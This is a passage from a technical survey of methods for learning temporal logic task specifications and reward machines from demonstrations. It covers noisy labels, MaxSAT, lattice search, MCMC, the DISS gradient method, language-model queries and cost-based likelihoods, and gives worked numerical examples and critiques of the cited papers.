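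A model that assumes an error rate of 1 percent can cope with 25 percent of traces being in the wrong set, because the formula with the fewest mistakes always has the highest likelihood. A formula that misclassifies m of n traces has likelihood 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵐ · 0.01ᵐ, which falls as m grows. Any assumed error rate below one half gives the same ranking and changes only how much a mistake weighs relative to the prior. When half of the traces are in the wrong set, the labels carry no information.

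On the air missions, the program found ten formulas for air superiority within a second, each with an accuracy of 0.96 (23 of 24). One required only that friendly losses stay below a quarter and that the strike aircraft are never shot. The longer formula of Shah and colleagues, with at least seven clauses, fit similarly well. Neither result was tested on new missions, but the comparison suggests the extra clauses did little to explain the expert's verdicts.

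### Choosing the formula with the fewest mistakes

Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the labelled traces, without using probabilities. Their program translates the problem into maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), where the solver must satisfy the constraints that encode the formula's grammar and meaning while matching as many labels as possible. The program starts with formulas of size one and increases the size until the fraction of misclassified traces is at most κ.

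For formulas of a given size, minimising mistakes is the same as maximising the flat likelihood with equal error rates below one half. The two methods differ in how they trade accuracy against length. In the model of Kim and colleagues, avoiding one mistake raises a formula's score by ln 99, or 4.6 nats, and each clause lowers it by 0.36, so adding up to 12 clauses to correct one label still improves the score. With a threshold, mistakes carry no penalty unless their share exceeds κ, in which case the program rejects the formula. On the 24 air missions, a κ of 0.05 would allow one mistake. A κ of one third would allow eight, and the formula "true" would then be accepted for air superiority.

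Unequal numbers of good and bad runs make this problem worse. Gaglione and colleagues give the example of one good run and 99 bad ones, where the formula "false" misclassifies only 1 percent of the runs. In a variant that builds a decision tree out of small formulas, they give each class half the total weight, so "false" has a weighted error of one half.

They tested the main method on 148 sets of traces generated from common LTL patterns, with a limit of 15 minutes per set. An exact learner ran out of time on 36 sets with clean labels and on 124 after the researchers flipped up to 5 percent of the labels. With κ at 0.1, the MaxSAT learner ran out of time on 26 clean sets and 40 noisy ones. Tolerating mistakes therefore saves time, but these results don't show that the learner finds the right formula. Its formulas for the noisy sets had 2.5 distinct subformulas on average, whereas nine of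 the twelve patterns used to generate the data have at least five.

### A wrong label is not a failed attempt

A demonstrator may fail at the task, and a judge may mislabel the result. These errors need separate probabilities. Let p be the demonstrator's competence, q the formula's chance satisfaction rate and η the judge's error rate. Multiplying the maximum-entropy likelihood by the probability of the label gives the following weights, relative to a random agent:

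| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Run satisfies the formula | (p/q) · (1 − η) | (p/q) · η |
| Run violates the formula | ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) · η | ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) · (1 − η) |

Suppose a clumsy demonstrator fails 30 percent of the time and a careful judge mislabels 1 percent of runs, so a single ε cannot represent both error rates. Without labels, the learner has to tolerate frequent violations and can't easily rule out a formula that is too strict. With labels, it can attribute rejected failures to the demonstrator without assuming any labelling error. An accepted run that violates the formula does require a labelling error, and because these are rare, such a run is strong evidence against the formula.

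Labels could reverse the ranking in the dinner-table example. With a demonstrator failure rate of 0.05 and no labels, the false fork rule led the true formula by about 1 nat, although four of the 71 runs broke it. Suppose a judge with a 1 percent error rate had checked and accepted all 71 runs. Each of the four would then count against the false rule by a further ln 99, or about 4.6 nats. That adds up to 18.4 nats, so the false rule would trail by about 17.

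The likelihood of a rejected run also depends on why the run was produced. If a teacher deliberately shows a random bad example, its weight is 1/(1 − q), which equals the clause-count weight when q = 2⁻ᴺ. If the run is a sincere attempt that failed, the weight is multiplied by 1 − p, and a causal model can also learn from the moves that led up to the failure. In a teacher's bad example, those moves should be interpreted the opposite way, because the teacher was steering towards the violation.

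All these formulas assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to the content of the run. Kim and colleagues' random swaps and Gaglione and colleagues' random inversions satisfy that assumption. But a human judge is more likely to err on borderline runs, or to miss the same brief violation every time. The learner would then find a temporal logic formula that reproduces the judge's systematic errors, and more labels from the same judge would only increase its confidence in that formula.

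Recordings can also be faulty even when the attempt and the label are both right. Fahim and colleagues allow for wrongly recorded truth values and also set a threshold κ for misclassified traces. In one test, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four cases, their program instead inferred that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. This reverses the rule and omits the temperature.

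## How are probable formulas found among so many?

A computer can use a likelihood and a prior to score any one formula, but there are far too many formulas to score them all. For the dinner table, the template of Shah and colleagues allows about 2.4 billion formulas if the orderings can form trees. There are about 69 billion four-state automata that read four colours, although many of them are the same machine with its states renamed. It also isn't known in advance whether four states are enough.

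A program that fits a reward can usually follow a gradient, repeatedly changing each weight slightly in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. A formula has no weights to adjust, and no formula lies halfway between "always avoid lava" and "eventually recharge". Even a small edit abruptly changes the set of permitted runs, and with it the competence and the chance satisfaction rate, on which the maximum-entropy likelihood depends. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that most earlier learners therefore either listed formulas one by one or altered them at random and kept the improvements.

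### Skipping formulas that cannot win

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found a way to leave most candidates unscored. The costly part of a maximum-entropy score is the chance satisfaction rate. But if formula A implies formula B and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula A scores at least as high, so the program never needs B's chance rate. (Lemma 2 in the preprint prints the underlying inequality the wrong way round, as if a higher chance rate gave a higher score. The proof beneath it has the right direction.)

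The program saves the most work when the candidates form a chain, each implying the next. The number of demonstrations that satisfy a formula never decreases along the chain, so with five demonstrations the chain has at most six stretches in which that number is constant. Only the strictest formula in each stretch can be the most probable. The program finds these formulas by binary search, so it computes at most six chance rates even for a chain of 1,000 candidates.

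Real candidates usually form a lattice rather than a single chain, because often neither of two formulas implies the other. The program stores this lattice as a diagram of implications running from "false" to "true". Starting from "false", it counts how many demonstrations satisfy each formula. If an immediate predecessor has the same count, the same demonstrations must satisfy both, so the program skips the formula. Otherwise it computes the formula's chance rate and keeps the best score so far.

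In the test that recovered the drying rule from five demonstrations, the 930 candidates included odd ones such as "the robot must be wet before it enters lava". The search computed chance rates for 172 of them, about 18 percent, and took about 95 seconds. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report an improvement of about 5.5-fold over brute force, which roughly matches the reduction in the number of chance rates computed. The speedup was probably smaller, about fourfold, because computing all 930 at the reported average of 0.4 seconds each would have taken a little over six minutes.

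Brute force also doesn't require the diagram, which a logic solver had to build by working out which candidates imply which. The 930 formulas make about 432,000 pairs, but a million formulas would make about 500 billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that the solver can work on many pairs in parallel, that standard temporal logic identities would supply most of the implications, and that the same diagram can be reused for every grid with the same propositions. These are good reasons to use a lattice for a few thousand candidates, but not for billions.

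The shortcut also depends on the scoring rule. If the prior favours short formulas, a loose formula may outscore a stricter, longer one. The causal model can also rank the stricter formula lower when the same runs satisfy both.

### A random walk through the formulas

Shah and colleagues want the whole posterior and not just its peak, so they use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program walks at random from formula to formula in such a way that, in the long run, it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. At the formula φ, it proposes another formula φ′ with probability g(φ′ | φ). According to the Metropolis–Hastings rule, it accepts the proposal with probability

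min(1, [P(D | φ′) · P(φ′) · g(φ | φ′)] / [P(D | φ) · P(φ) · g(φ′ | φ)]).

If the program rejects the proposed formula, it keeps φ and counts it again. The normalising sum in Bayes' rule cancels in the acceptance ratio, so the program only has to compare two formulas at a time. The g terms correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other.

Suppose the current formula has four clauses, and the program proposes to add a fifth, "if the bowl is needed, it must eventually be in place". All five demonstrations satisfy the short formula, but one of them violates the long one. With the clause-count likelihood and a violation weight of 0.05, the calculation is:

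- The four runs that satisfy both formulas each double the likelihood, for a factor of 16.
- The fifth run had a weight of 2⁴ = 16 and now has a weight of 0.05, for a factor of 1/320.
- The prior includes the clause with probability 0.8 and omits it with probability 0.2, for a factor of 4.

The product is 16 · 4 / 320 = 0.2. If the program is equally likely to propose adding the clause and removing it, it accepts the addition one time in five and always accepts the removal. It therefore spends five times as long at the short formula as at the long one, which matches the ratio of their posteriors.

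A program might instead redraw the clause from its prior. It would then propose the addition four times as often as the removal. The g terms cut the acceptance probability from 0.2 to 0.05, so the long-run proportions stay the same.

If all five runs satisfied both formulas, the ratio would be 2⁵ · 4 = 128 in favour of the longer one. The walk would accept the addition immediately, then accept each proposed removal with probability 1/128.

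The sampler's visits produce a set of weighted formulas, which a robot can use to judge a new run better than it could with the MAP formula alone. Suppose three formulas have posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a new run violates the most probable one but satisfies the other two. The run is unacceptable under the MAP formula, but it has a 60 percent chance of being acceptable under the full posterior. The robot could then ask whether the run is acceptable instead of trusting a formula that is probably wrong. The posterior also shows which clauses the leading formulas share, so the robot can rely on those and treat the rest as uncertain.

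### Has the walk gone on long enough?

Shah and colleagues wrote their model in WebPPL, a programming language in which the prior is a short program that makes random choices and a general-purpose sampler does the inference. They drew 10,000 samples and used 100 as burn-in, the early samples that still depend on the starting point. Their run times imply about 17 samples a second for five demonstrations and about two for fifty. Fixing the number of samples avoids the explosion in run time that occurs in an exhaustive search as formulas get longer.

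However, the theory guarantees the right proportions only if the walk runs forever and can reach every formula. In the dinner-table task, 10,000 samples can cover at most 10,000 of the 2.4 billion formulas. That would be enough if the scores guided the walk towards good formulas, but the clause-count likelihood often doesn't, because it gives a run that violates a formula the same weight whether the formula is nearly right or completely wrong.

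Suppose every demonstration completes eight subtasks in the same order, and the prior allows only complete sequences. One of the 40,320 possible sequences fits the demonstrations. The others all have the same likelihood, so the likelihood can't guide the walk toward the right one. If each sample were an independent random sequence, 10,000 samples would have about a 22 percent chance of including it. Priors that allow chains or trees make the search easier because the walk can add orderings a few at a time.

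One published result suggests that the walk stopped too soon. In the simulated task of visiting four points in a fixed order, inference with the tree-shaped prior still missed some correct orderings after 30 demonstrations. The exact posterior is very unlikely to have missed them, because omitting a single ordering divides the likelihood by 2³⁰, about a billion, while this prior favours the closest incomplete formula by a factor of only ten. Unless some demonstrations broke the rule the agent was programmed to follow, the sampler must have failed to reach the most probable formula.

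The cause may be how the prior builds its trees. It inserts the points one at a time, and a new point can go below the existing ones but never above them. If the program inserts point 4 first, point 4 can't end up last in the sequence. To move it there, the walk has to change the order of insertion, which can also put the other points in an order that every run violates. The walk would almost never accept such a step.

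A walk in this position produces a narrow posterior, which suggests high confidence. The spread of a posterior is therefore a safe guide to uncertainty only if several walks from different starting formulas agree. Checking this takes little effort and is especially useful when someone plans to act on the probabilities.

### Explaining the paths not taken

Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, obtains a gradient by differentiating with respect to something other than the formula. It starts from the surprise of the demonstrations, −ln P(D | φ), with the likelihood taken from the causal model. The aim is to minimise an energy, a weighted sum of the surprise and the length of the candidate's description.

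The program first merges the demonstrations into a prefix tree, in which they share a branch until they differ. Some nodes are the agent's choices, and others are chance events, such as a possible slip. Every path the agent did not take leaves this tree at some node, called the path's pivot.

Each pivot has a value. At a choice, it is the log-sum-exp of the values of the actions the agent did not take. At a chance event, it is the average value of the outcomes that did not occur. The soft Bellman recursion can compute the probability of every recorded action from these pivot values alone, however large the rest of the grid is. The surprise is a smooth function of the pivot values, so it has a gradient:

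∂h/∂Vₖ = Σ nᵢⱼ · (pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ).

Here h is the surprise and Vₖ is the value of pivot k. The sum runs over the recorded actions, each leading from node i to node j, and nᵢⱼ is how often the action occurs. The term pᵢₖ is the probability that the modelled agent, starting at i, leaves the tree at k.

Suppose the model gives a recorded action a probability of 0.1 and the alternatives a combined probability of 0.9. The surprise is 2.30 nats, and its derivative with respect to the value of the alternatives is 0.9. If that value falls by 1, the recorded action's probability rises to 0.23 and the surprise drops to 1.46. For a pivot further along the recorded path, the derivative is negative. Raising the pivot's value lowers the surprise, because the recorded action then leads to better prospects.

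A learner cannot set pivot values directly, but it can change them by changing the task. If a formula stops accepting a path, the value of that path's pivot falls, and if it starts accepting one, the value rises. DISS therefore repeats four steps:

1. It finds a small automaton that agrees with the current list of labelled paths, which is empty at first.
2. It plans for that automaton and computes the gradient at every pivot.
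3. It picks a pivot, favouring those with steep gradients, and samples a path that the modelled agent might take from there. If the derivative is positive, it looks for a path that the automaton accepts and labels it a failure. If the derivative is negative, it looks for one that the automaton rejects and labels it a success.
4. It adds the new label to the list and fits another automaton.

This turns learning from demonstrations into a series of problems with labelled examples, for which good solvers already exist. The solver used in the experiments lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with the labels and picks one at random, favouring smaller ones. To avoid overfitting, Vazquez-Chanlatte uses the gradient only to identify which path needs an explanation, not to minimise the surprise directly.

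The labels are guesses, and some will be wrong, so the program needs a way to back out of them. It uses simulated annealing. A candidate with lower energy always replaces the current one, and a candidate whose energy is higher by ΔU replaces it with probability e^(−ΔU/T). The temperature T falls from 101 to 1 over 100 iterations. A candidate that is worse by 5 has a 95 percent chance of acceptance at the start and a 0.7 percent chance at the end. At regular intervals, the program also returns to one of the best candidates so far. (The 2021 paper prints the weights for choosing a pivot with a stray minus sign, which would favour the flattest gradients. The thesis corrects it, but the pseudocode in both versions reverses the acceptance test.)

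### From a wet tile to a drying rule

In the windy-grid run where the agent slips into the water and detours to a brown tile, the choice to detour is surprising if the current candidate is "recharge and avoid lava". With a planning horizon of 15 steps, the gradient at this choice is positive and steeper than at any other pivot.

The program samples a path that leaves the recorded run here and goes directly to the charger. The candidate accepts this path, so the program labels it a failure. Before refitting, the program drops the white tiles and merges repeated colours, which reduces the path to "blue, yellow".

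An automaton could reject "blue, yellow" by forbidding the agent to recharge after getting wet. But then a wet agent could never succeed, and its visit to the brown tile would have no purpose. The recorded run stops before the agent reaches a charger, and the gradient at its end is negative because the earlier moves make more sense if they can still lead to success. The program can therefore label the continuation "blue, brown, yellow" a success. To accept this sequence and reject "blue, yellow", an automaton has to track whether the agent has dried off, a requirement that did not have to be specified in advance.

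### Results from one or two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS in two ways. In the easier test, they gave the learner only the unfinished run but specified in advance that the task required recharging and avoiding lava. In the harder one, they gave it two complete runs, one straight to a charger and one through water and a drying tile, and let it choose any automaton that reads the four colours. They compared DISS with a program that tried the smallest automata first and with a version of DISS that picked its pivots at random.

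DISS found better automata in fewer iterations than either competing method. It needed fewer than six iterations in the easier test. In the harder test, the energy fell sharply at iteration 15, when DISS found that touching lava means permanent failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte later repeated the tests with other settings and took the median of five runs. With a strong preference for steep gradients, the easier test took one or two iterations, compared with 13 for enumeration, although the learner was now also given two sequences that counted as successes. The harder test took between 10 and 30 iterations.

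The run times in the 2021 paper show a less dramatic advantage.

| Run time in seconds | DISS | Random pivots | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfinished run | 353 | 464 | 820 |
| Two complete runs | 542 | 764 | 617 |

Planning takes most of this time, at 4 to 10 seconds for each new automaton. DISS often revisits automata, so it computes fewer plans. The gradient helps, since random pivots were slower in both tests. But both tests use the same small grid, and the enumeration program is only a stand-in for earlier methods, which search through different kinds of formulas.

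The automata that DISS learned contain the drying rule, but they differ from the true task in which sequences they accept after the agent has recharged. On this grid, with a planning horizon of 15 steps, the agent's journey effectively ends at the leftmost charger. Automata that differ in what they allow after that point therefore predict nearly the same behaviour, and many have exactly the same energy. A better search wouldn't help, because the demonstrations don't contain the information needed to tell these automata apart.

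The method also assumes that no two actions at a recorded state have the same effect. In a corner, for example, moving into either wall may leave the agent where it is. If the agent made one of these moves, the program may treat the other as a path not taken and label it a failure, although both produce the same path. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all actions as identical until some candidate task gives them different values.

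### Adding answers from a language model

People can often describe part of a task in words. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) combined DISS with a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, and gave the model a description of the grid task. When they asked language models for a complete automaton in early trials, the result looked almost random. So they asked only whether particular sequences, such as "blue, yellow", were acceptable, and restricted the answer to "yes", "no" or "unsure".

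To choose a question, the program finds two small automata that fit all the labels so far and a sequence on which they disagree. The answer eliminates at least one of them. If the model is unsure, the program asks a different question, and DISS can supply the missing label by inferring it from the demonstrations.

Allowing the model to answer "unsure" improved the results. Without that option, its reasoning was often inconclusive but it gave a definite answer anyway, which added spurious features to the automaton. A classic algorithm for learning automata did worse than choosing questions based on disagreement between the plausible candidates. The algorithm queries every transition, including many that don't distinguish those candidates, and each unnecessary query is another chance for a false answer.

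Without any questions, the program is plain DISS, which did not reach the energy of the true automaton within the allowed iterations. So although DISS found better automata than the methods it was compared with earlier, that doesn't show it can find the right one. With up to 32 questions per iteration, many runs recovered the task exactly, and others found automata almost indistinguishable from it on this grid.

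Even when the description contained all three rules, the program needed 5 to 15 iterations to learn a good automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations are still necessary. This may be partly because they used Mixtral, which is much weaker than the models of 2026 and could misapply rules it was given. The case for demonstrations is stronger when the description leaves out the drying rule. With the questions based on disagreement, leaving it out made little difference, because DISS could infer the missing labels from what the agent did.

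### Rewards with more than two values

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses annealing to search for reward machines. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a numerical reward at each transition instead of accepting or rejecting the whole run. It can therefore assign a reward of 2 to strong coffee and 1 to weak coffee, which an all-or-nothing formula cannot do.

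Their program has to know the number of memory states and the possible rewards in advance. It starts with a random machine and proposes changes to its transitions and rewards. Changing one entry at a time left the search stuck, so the program changes about half of them at first and only a few later. The prior favours transitions that pay nothing and leave the memory unchanged. The program accepts a new machine R₂ in place of R₁ with probability

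min(1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) · P(R₂) / P(R₁)).

Topper and colleagues apply the exponent 1/T only to the likelihood, whereas ordinary annealing would apply it to the prior as well. They leave the prior at full strength because their likelihood ratios are so extreme that it would otherwise have no influence. They use the same rule, with T at its minimum, to choose the final machine. In the recharging task that minimum is 200, which gives 1,000 demonstrations the weight of five. The chosen machine therefore maximises a posterior that gives the evidence much less weight than the one they set out to maximise.

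They tested the program on three grids and kept the best of three searches on each. An agent that optimised the inferred reward earned as much as the noisy expert on the recharging grid (1.0 on average) and more on the two coffee grids (0.68 against 0.55, and 2.0 against 1.37). But earning the reward is an easier test than inferring the task. On the recharging grid, the learned machine had no drying rule, even though the program had seen 1,000 runs. The best route avoids water, so the expert's behaviour gave little evidence of the rule, and the agent could earn the full reward without it. If that route flooded, the agent might recharge while wet.

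Topper and colleagues' abstract reports a favourable comparison with an existing method for binary rewards, the lattice search of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, but they never ran that search. They explain that their millions of candidate formulas would make trillions of pairs, which would take weeks or months to check. This is a fair objection to the lattice, but it doesn't show which method infers tasks more accurately. The lattice search did recover the drying rule on a similar grid, though the demonstrations were designed to show the rule and the short list of candidates contained it. DISS would have been a more suitable comparison, since it learns binary tasks from demonstrations and needs no lattice.

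A more recent method, from *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), does not use random search. It starts from the agent's action probabilities after every history up to a certain length. If two histories end on the same tile but lead to different action probabilities, the agent's memory must differ too. Each such pair becomes a constraint, and a logic solver searches for the smallest reward machine that satisfies them all. Ordinary reward inference then estimates the reward values.

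This provably recovers a machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one if the histories are long enough. A sufficient length is the number of world states multiplied by the square of the maximum number of memory states allowed. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 16-tile grid, with at most four memory states, this is 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough in practice. The solver found the true machine, apart from the names of its states, in less than a second.

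The proof requires exact action probabilities, and Shehab and colleagues leave finite sets of demonstrations to future work. Frequencies estimated from a limited number of runs will almost always differ slightly between two histories, even if the agent's memory is the same after both. Without a likelihood or some other statistical test to decide which differences to ignore, a program would treat them all as real and keep adding memory states.

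## What does an efficient or wasteful route reveal about the task?

People usually try to do a task without wasting effort, but the main likelihood models for all-or-nothing tasks reward success, not efficiency. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's causal-entropy agent does favour purposeful moves, but only because they raise its chance of succeeding before time runs out.

A cost-based likelihood assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the formula and keeps some cost low, such as distance, time or energy. One possible explanation for a detour is then that a rule made the shorter route unacceptable.

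### A four-step detour

Let c(ξ) be the cost of a run ξ, and c*(φ) the cost of the cheapest run that satisfies φ. The Boltzmann form of the likelihood falls exponentially with the excess cost:

P(ξ | φ) = exp(−β · [c(ξ) − c*(φ)]) / Z(φ) if ξ satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise.

Z(φ) makes the probabilities sum to 1, and β sets how strongly the demonstrator avoids extra cost. At β = 0, all satisfying runs are equally likely. (To tolerate failures, a learner could give the satisfying runs a total probability equal to the demonstrator's competence and spread the rest over violating runs.)

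Suppose a building has three routes to a charger. The direct route takes 6 steps. The other two pass a drying tile and take 10 and 12 steps. The demonstrator takes the 10-step route, a detour of four steps. With β = 1, two candidate formulas give the routes these probabilities:

| Route | "Recharge" | "Dry off, then recharge" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 6 steps | 0.980 | 0 |
| Past the drying tile, 10 steps | 0.018 | 0.881 |
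| Past the drying tile, 12 steps | 0.002 | 0.119 |

The detour is about 49 times as likely under the formula with the drying rule. If the demonstrator chose evenly among the permitted routes, the factor would be only 1.5, and matching that evidence would take ten such runs.

The length of the observed run does not affect this comparison. The 12-step route also favours the drying rule by 49 to 1, because c(ξ) is the same under both formulas and cancels. The evidence is that the demonstrator did not take the direct route, which "recharge" permits. This is the size principle again, except that runs with lower c count for more.

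The strength of the evidence depends heavily on β. At β = 0.25, which describes a much less efficient demonstrator, the factor drops from 49 to 2.7. The detour is also consistent with more than one rule. "Recharge, but keep out of the direct corridor" permits the same two routes as the drying rule, so it has the same likelihood. To tell the two rules apart, the learner would need a demonstration on another map, such as one with the drying tile in the direct corridor.

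### Inferring the goal before the run ends

A robot that shares a floor with other robots or people needs to know where they are going before they get there. For this purpose, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2021), in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference*, apply the Boltzmann form to one move at a time. The probability of moving from cell x to a neighbouring cell x′ is proportional to

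exp(−β · [ω(x, x′) + C(x′, φ)]),

where ω(x, x′) is the cost of the move and C(x′, φ) is the cost of the cheapest path from x′ that satisfies φ. Suppose β = 1, each move costs 1, and the goal lies due east on an open grid. A move east then has a probability of 0.71. Each of the other three moves has a probability of only 0.10, because it adds two steps to the journey. If the goal lies to the north-east instead, a move north has a probability of 0.44. A single step north therefore favours the north-eastern goal by a factor of about 4.6.

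The program needs the complete map and the cost of every move. In each candidate formula in the experiments, every marked region is either one to visit or one to avoid. Five regions therefore give 32 formulas, none of which specifies the order of visits.

Because the goal may change along the way, the program mixes the posterior with a uniform distribution after each move, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. With 32 candidates, this caps the odds between any two formulas at about 76 to 1 before the next move. The program also computes C as if the task were just beginning, so a region the robot has already visited counts as unvisited. Both choices suit a collision warning, which needs only the current goal, but they would make it harder to infer a complete task.

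Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the program on simulated robots and on 277 path segments from people walking between five places in a room. Its forecasts of the position ten moves ahead were correct nearly 70 percent of the time, with similar accuracy for people and simulated robots. But a forecast counted as correct if it gave the actual cell a probability of at least 0.01, so a correct forecast could be spread over as many as 100 cells. The result supports the assumption that people take fairly efficient routes. The test scored only positions, so it doesn't show how often the program inferred the right formula.

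Researchers in goal recognition have long used a similar method to infer which goal on a given list an agent is pursuing. For each goal, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method compares the lowest-cost plan that fits the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that does not, and puts the cost difference into a Boltzmann formula. In the building with three routes, the plan that fits the 10-step run is four steps longer than the alternative if the goal is "recharge", but two steps shorter if the goal includes the drying rule.

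Pereira, Fuggitti and De Giacomo (2021), in *Recognizing LTL_f/PLTL_f Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, extended this framework to temporal logic goals and to actions with several possible outcomes. Their program requires a specification of those outcomes, but not their probabilities. It also requires a list of goals that includes the true one, and they assume that the agent follows an optimal policy.

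To score a goal, the program first uses a planner to find a policy for it. The program then calculates a distance for each observed action, which is the average number of actions that remain after it. If an observed action never occurs under the policy, the program sets its distance to e⁵, about 148. The program divides each distance by the sum of the distances for all the goals, and multiplies the result by e if the policy never produces the last two observed actions in that order. The goal's score, E, is the average over all observed actions, and the program uses 1/(1 + E) as the likelihood.

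This is not a true likelihood, because the values do not sum to 1 over the possible observations. Averaging also means ten equally informative actions provide no more evidence than one, whereas in an ordinary likelihood their factors would multiply. In the worked example, a car is heading for one of three places, and the observer sees it change a tyre at a location that the policy for the first place never reaches. Pereira and colleagues report a posterior of 0.001 for that goal, but their printed equation gives about 0.19. Both values give the same ranking of goals, so the method can still pick the right one, but its output is not a calibrated probability.

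The rankings were good in tests. A longer account of the work, *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023), reports results on six sets of about 390 problems each. In one set, the agent had to achieve two conditions in a particular order, and the recogniser chose among four candidate goals on average. It identified the right goal in 68 percent of problems from a tenth of the actions (about two), 84 percent from about five actions, and 94 percent from the whole run. However, the observed agents were planning programs, and the recogniser used one of the same planners. Its accuracy could be much lower with people, who plan differently and sometimes make mistakes.

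### Counting the steps that break a rule

Cost can also measure how badly a run violates the formula. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) define a run's violation cost as the smallest number of steps one must delete for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. If a room is dirty for two of ten steps, the violation cost of "always clean" is at most 2. An all-or-nothing likelihood would treat this run the same as one in which the room was never clean.

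A formula's score is the demonstrator's violation cost minus that of an agent acting at random, so lower is better. Like the maximum-entropy likelihood, this comparison gives the formula "true" a score of zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz also prefer short formulas, but they do not fix how much weight to give length relative to fit. Their program returns every formula for which it found no alternative that is both shorter and a better fit.

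The program needs the transition probabilities and the propositions. It searches by genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best formulas so far, so it doesn't need a list of candidate formulas. In the experiments, Kasenberg and Scheutz restricted the search to formulas that begin with "always".

The state-based version of the score uses what happened in the recorded runs, while the action-based version estimates the violation cost that the demonstrator could expect from the chosen actions. The difference is clearest in a tiny world where an agent wants to be in a good state at every step. Trying to get there works 1 percent of the time, and not trying never works. In three runs of ten steps, the agent always tried and succeeded once.

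The action-based score returned "always good" in all 20 repetitions of the search. The state-based score returned "always good" in only two repetitions and "always false", a formula that no run can satisfy, in the other 18. An agent's effort can therefore reveal a goal it rarely achieves, as in the causal model. But even with the action-based score, some longer formulas fit better than the true one, which stayed on the list only because it was shorter.

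In a larger test, with 77 states, a robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, while its battery ran down. Every repetition returned "always clean", although the room was dirty at every recorded step, because a random agent would have left it dirtier for longer. The search covered the true formula but never returned it. "Always eventually clean" was shorter and scored about 0.05 better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same runs. That is reasonable for this room, but the formulas could lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The three demonstrations were identical, so they could not help to distinguish the formulas.

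The score also has no fixed relation to probability. A lead of 0.05 might be overwhelming or negligible evidence, depending on how careful the demonstrator is, and converting it to odds would require a parameter like β. With the action-based score, the search took about nine hours per repetition, so this version of the method is impractical for much larger worlds.

### Could the demonstrator have done it more cheaply?

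In *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) bound the cost of a demonstration instead of modeling its probability. They assume that every demonstration satisfies the true formula and that its cost is at most 1 + δ times the minimum cost of satisfying that formula. A candidate formula is therefore wrong if it permits a run with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.

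In the building with three routes, the demonstration took 10 steps. If δ is 0.5, a formula is ruled out when a run shorter than 6.7 steps satisfies it, so the 6-step route rules out "recharge". If δ is 0.7, the limit is 5.9 steps and "recharge" remains possible. The result changes abruptly when δ reaches two-thirds, whereas the Boltzmann form would shift gradually from one formula to the other.

The search alternates between a solver, which proposes the smallest formula that every demonstration satisfies, and a planner, which looks for a run that satisfies the same formula at a lower cost than the bound allows. If the planner finds such a run, the solver must propose a formula that rules it out. These runs serve as examples of failure, so nobody has to demonstrate any. They resemble the untaken paths that DISS relabels, except that here the cost bound justifies the label. Under mild assumptions,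 the method returns the smallest formula consistent with the demonstrations and the bound, if one exists.

Chou and colleagues assume that the learner is given a model of the robot's motion, the number of propositions and the general form of the cost function. It does not need the locations of the regions that define the propositions. It infers these using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for whether a path is locally optimal. If a small change would lower the cost of a locally optimal path, some constraint must rule it out. A bend in a shortest path through apparently open space therefore indicates the edge of a region.

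A route's length can even reveal the order of subtasks, but only if the required order makes the route longer. Chou and colleagues consider a task of visiting region 1 and then region 2. In one demonstration, this order is the shortest way to visit both regions. The demonstration rules out "visit either region", because skipping one would have been shorter, but it gives no evidence about the order. In another demonstration, from a different start, visiting region 2 first would have been shorter. The demonstrator still began with region 1, and the extra distance reveals the ordering rule.

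*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), an earlier version of the work, includes a test on a simulated robot arm with two human demonstrations and δ = 0.7. This meant a demonstration could cost up to 70 percent more than necessary, so only runs below 59 percent of its cost could eliminate a formula. The later paper adds a test on a physical arm, which learned to put soup in an open box and deliver it without spilling before delivering a second item. It is impressive that two demonstrations can be enough, though the demonstrators were at least trying to complete a clearly staged task.

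### A rule, or someone's usual route?

The saving in demonstrations depends on the assumption that detours are made for reasons connected with the task. Suppose the task in the three-route building is only to recharge, but the demonstrator avoids the direct corridor because the floor looks slippery. With β = 1 and equal priors on the two formulas, one run gives the false drying rule a posterior of 98 percent. If the demonstrator takes the same route five times, the odds in favor of the false rule grow to about 280 million to 1.

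Errors caused by clumsiness are easier to correct. Someone who takes a wrong turn once will probably take the direct route next time, which violates the drying rule and so eliminates it. Chou and colleagues' method can fail on such a pair of runs. If δ is 0.5 and both runs start from the same place on the same map, the detour rules out every formula that permits the direct route, and the second run rules out all the others, so no formula is left. A larger δ would prevent this, but it would also leave more wrong formulas in place.

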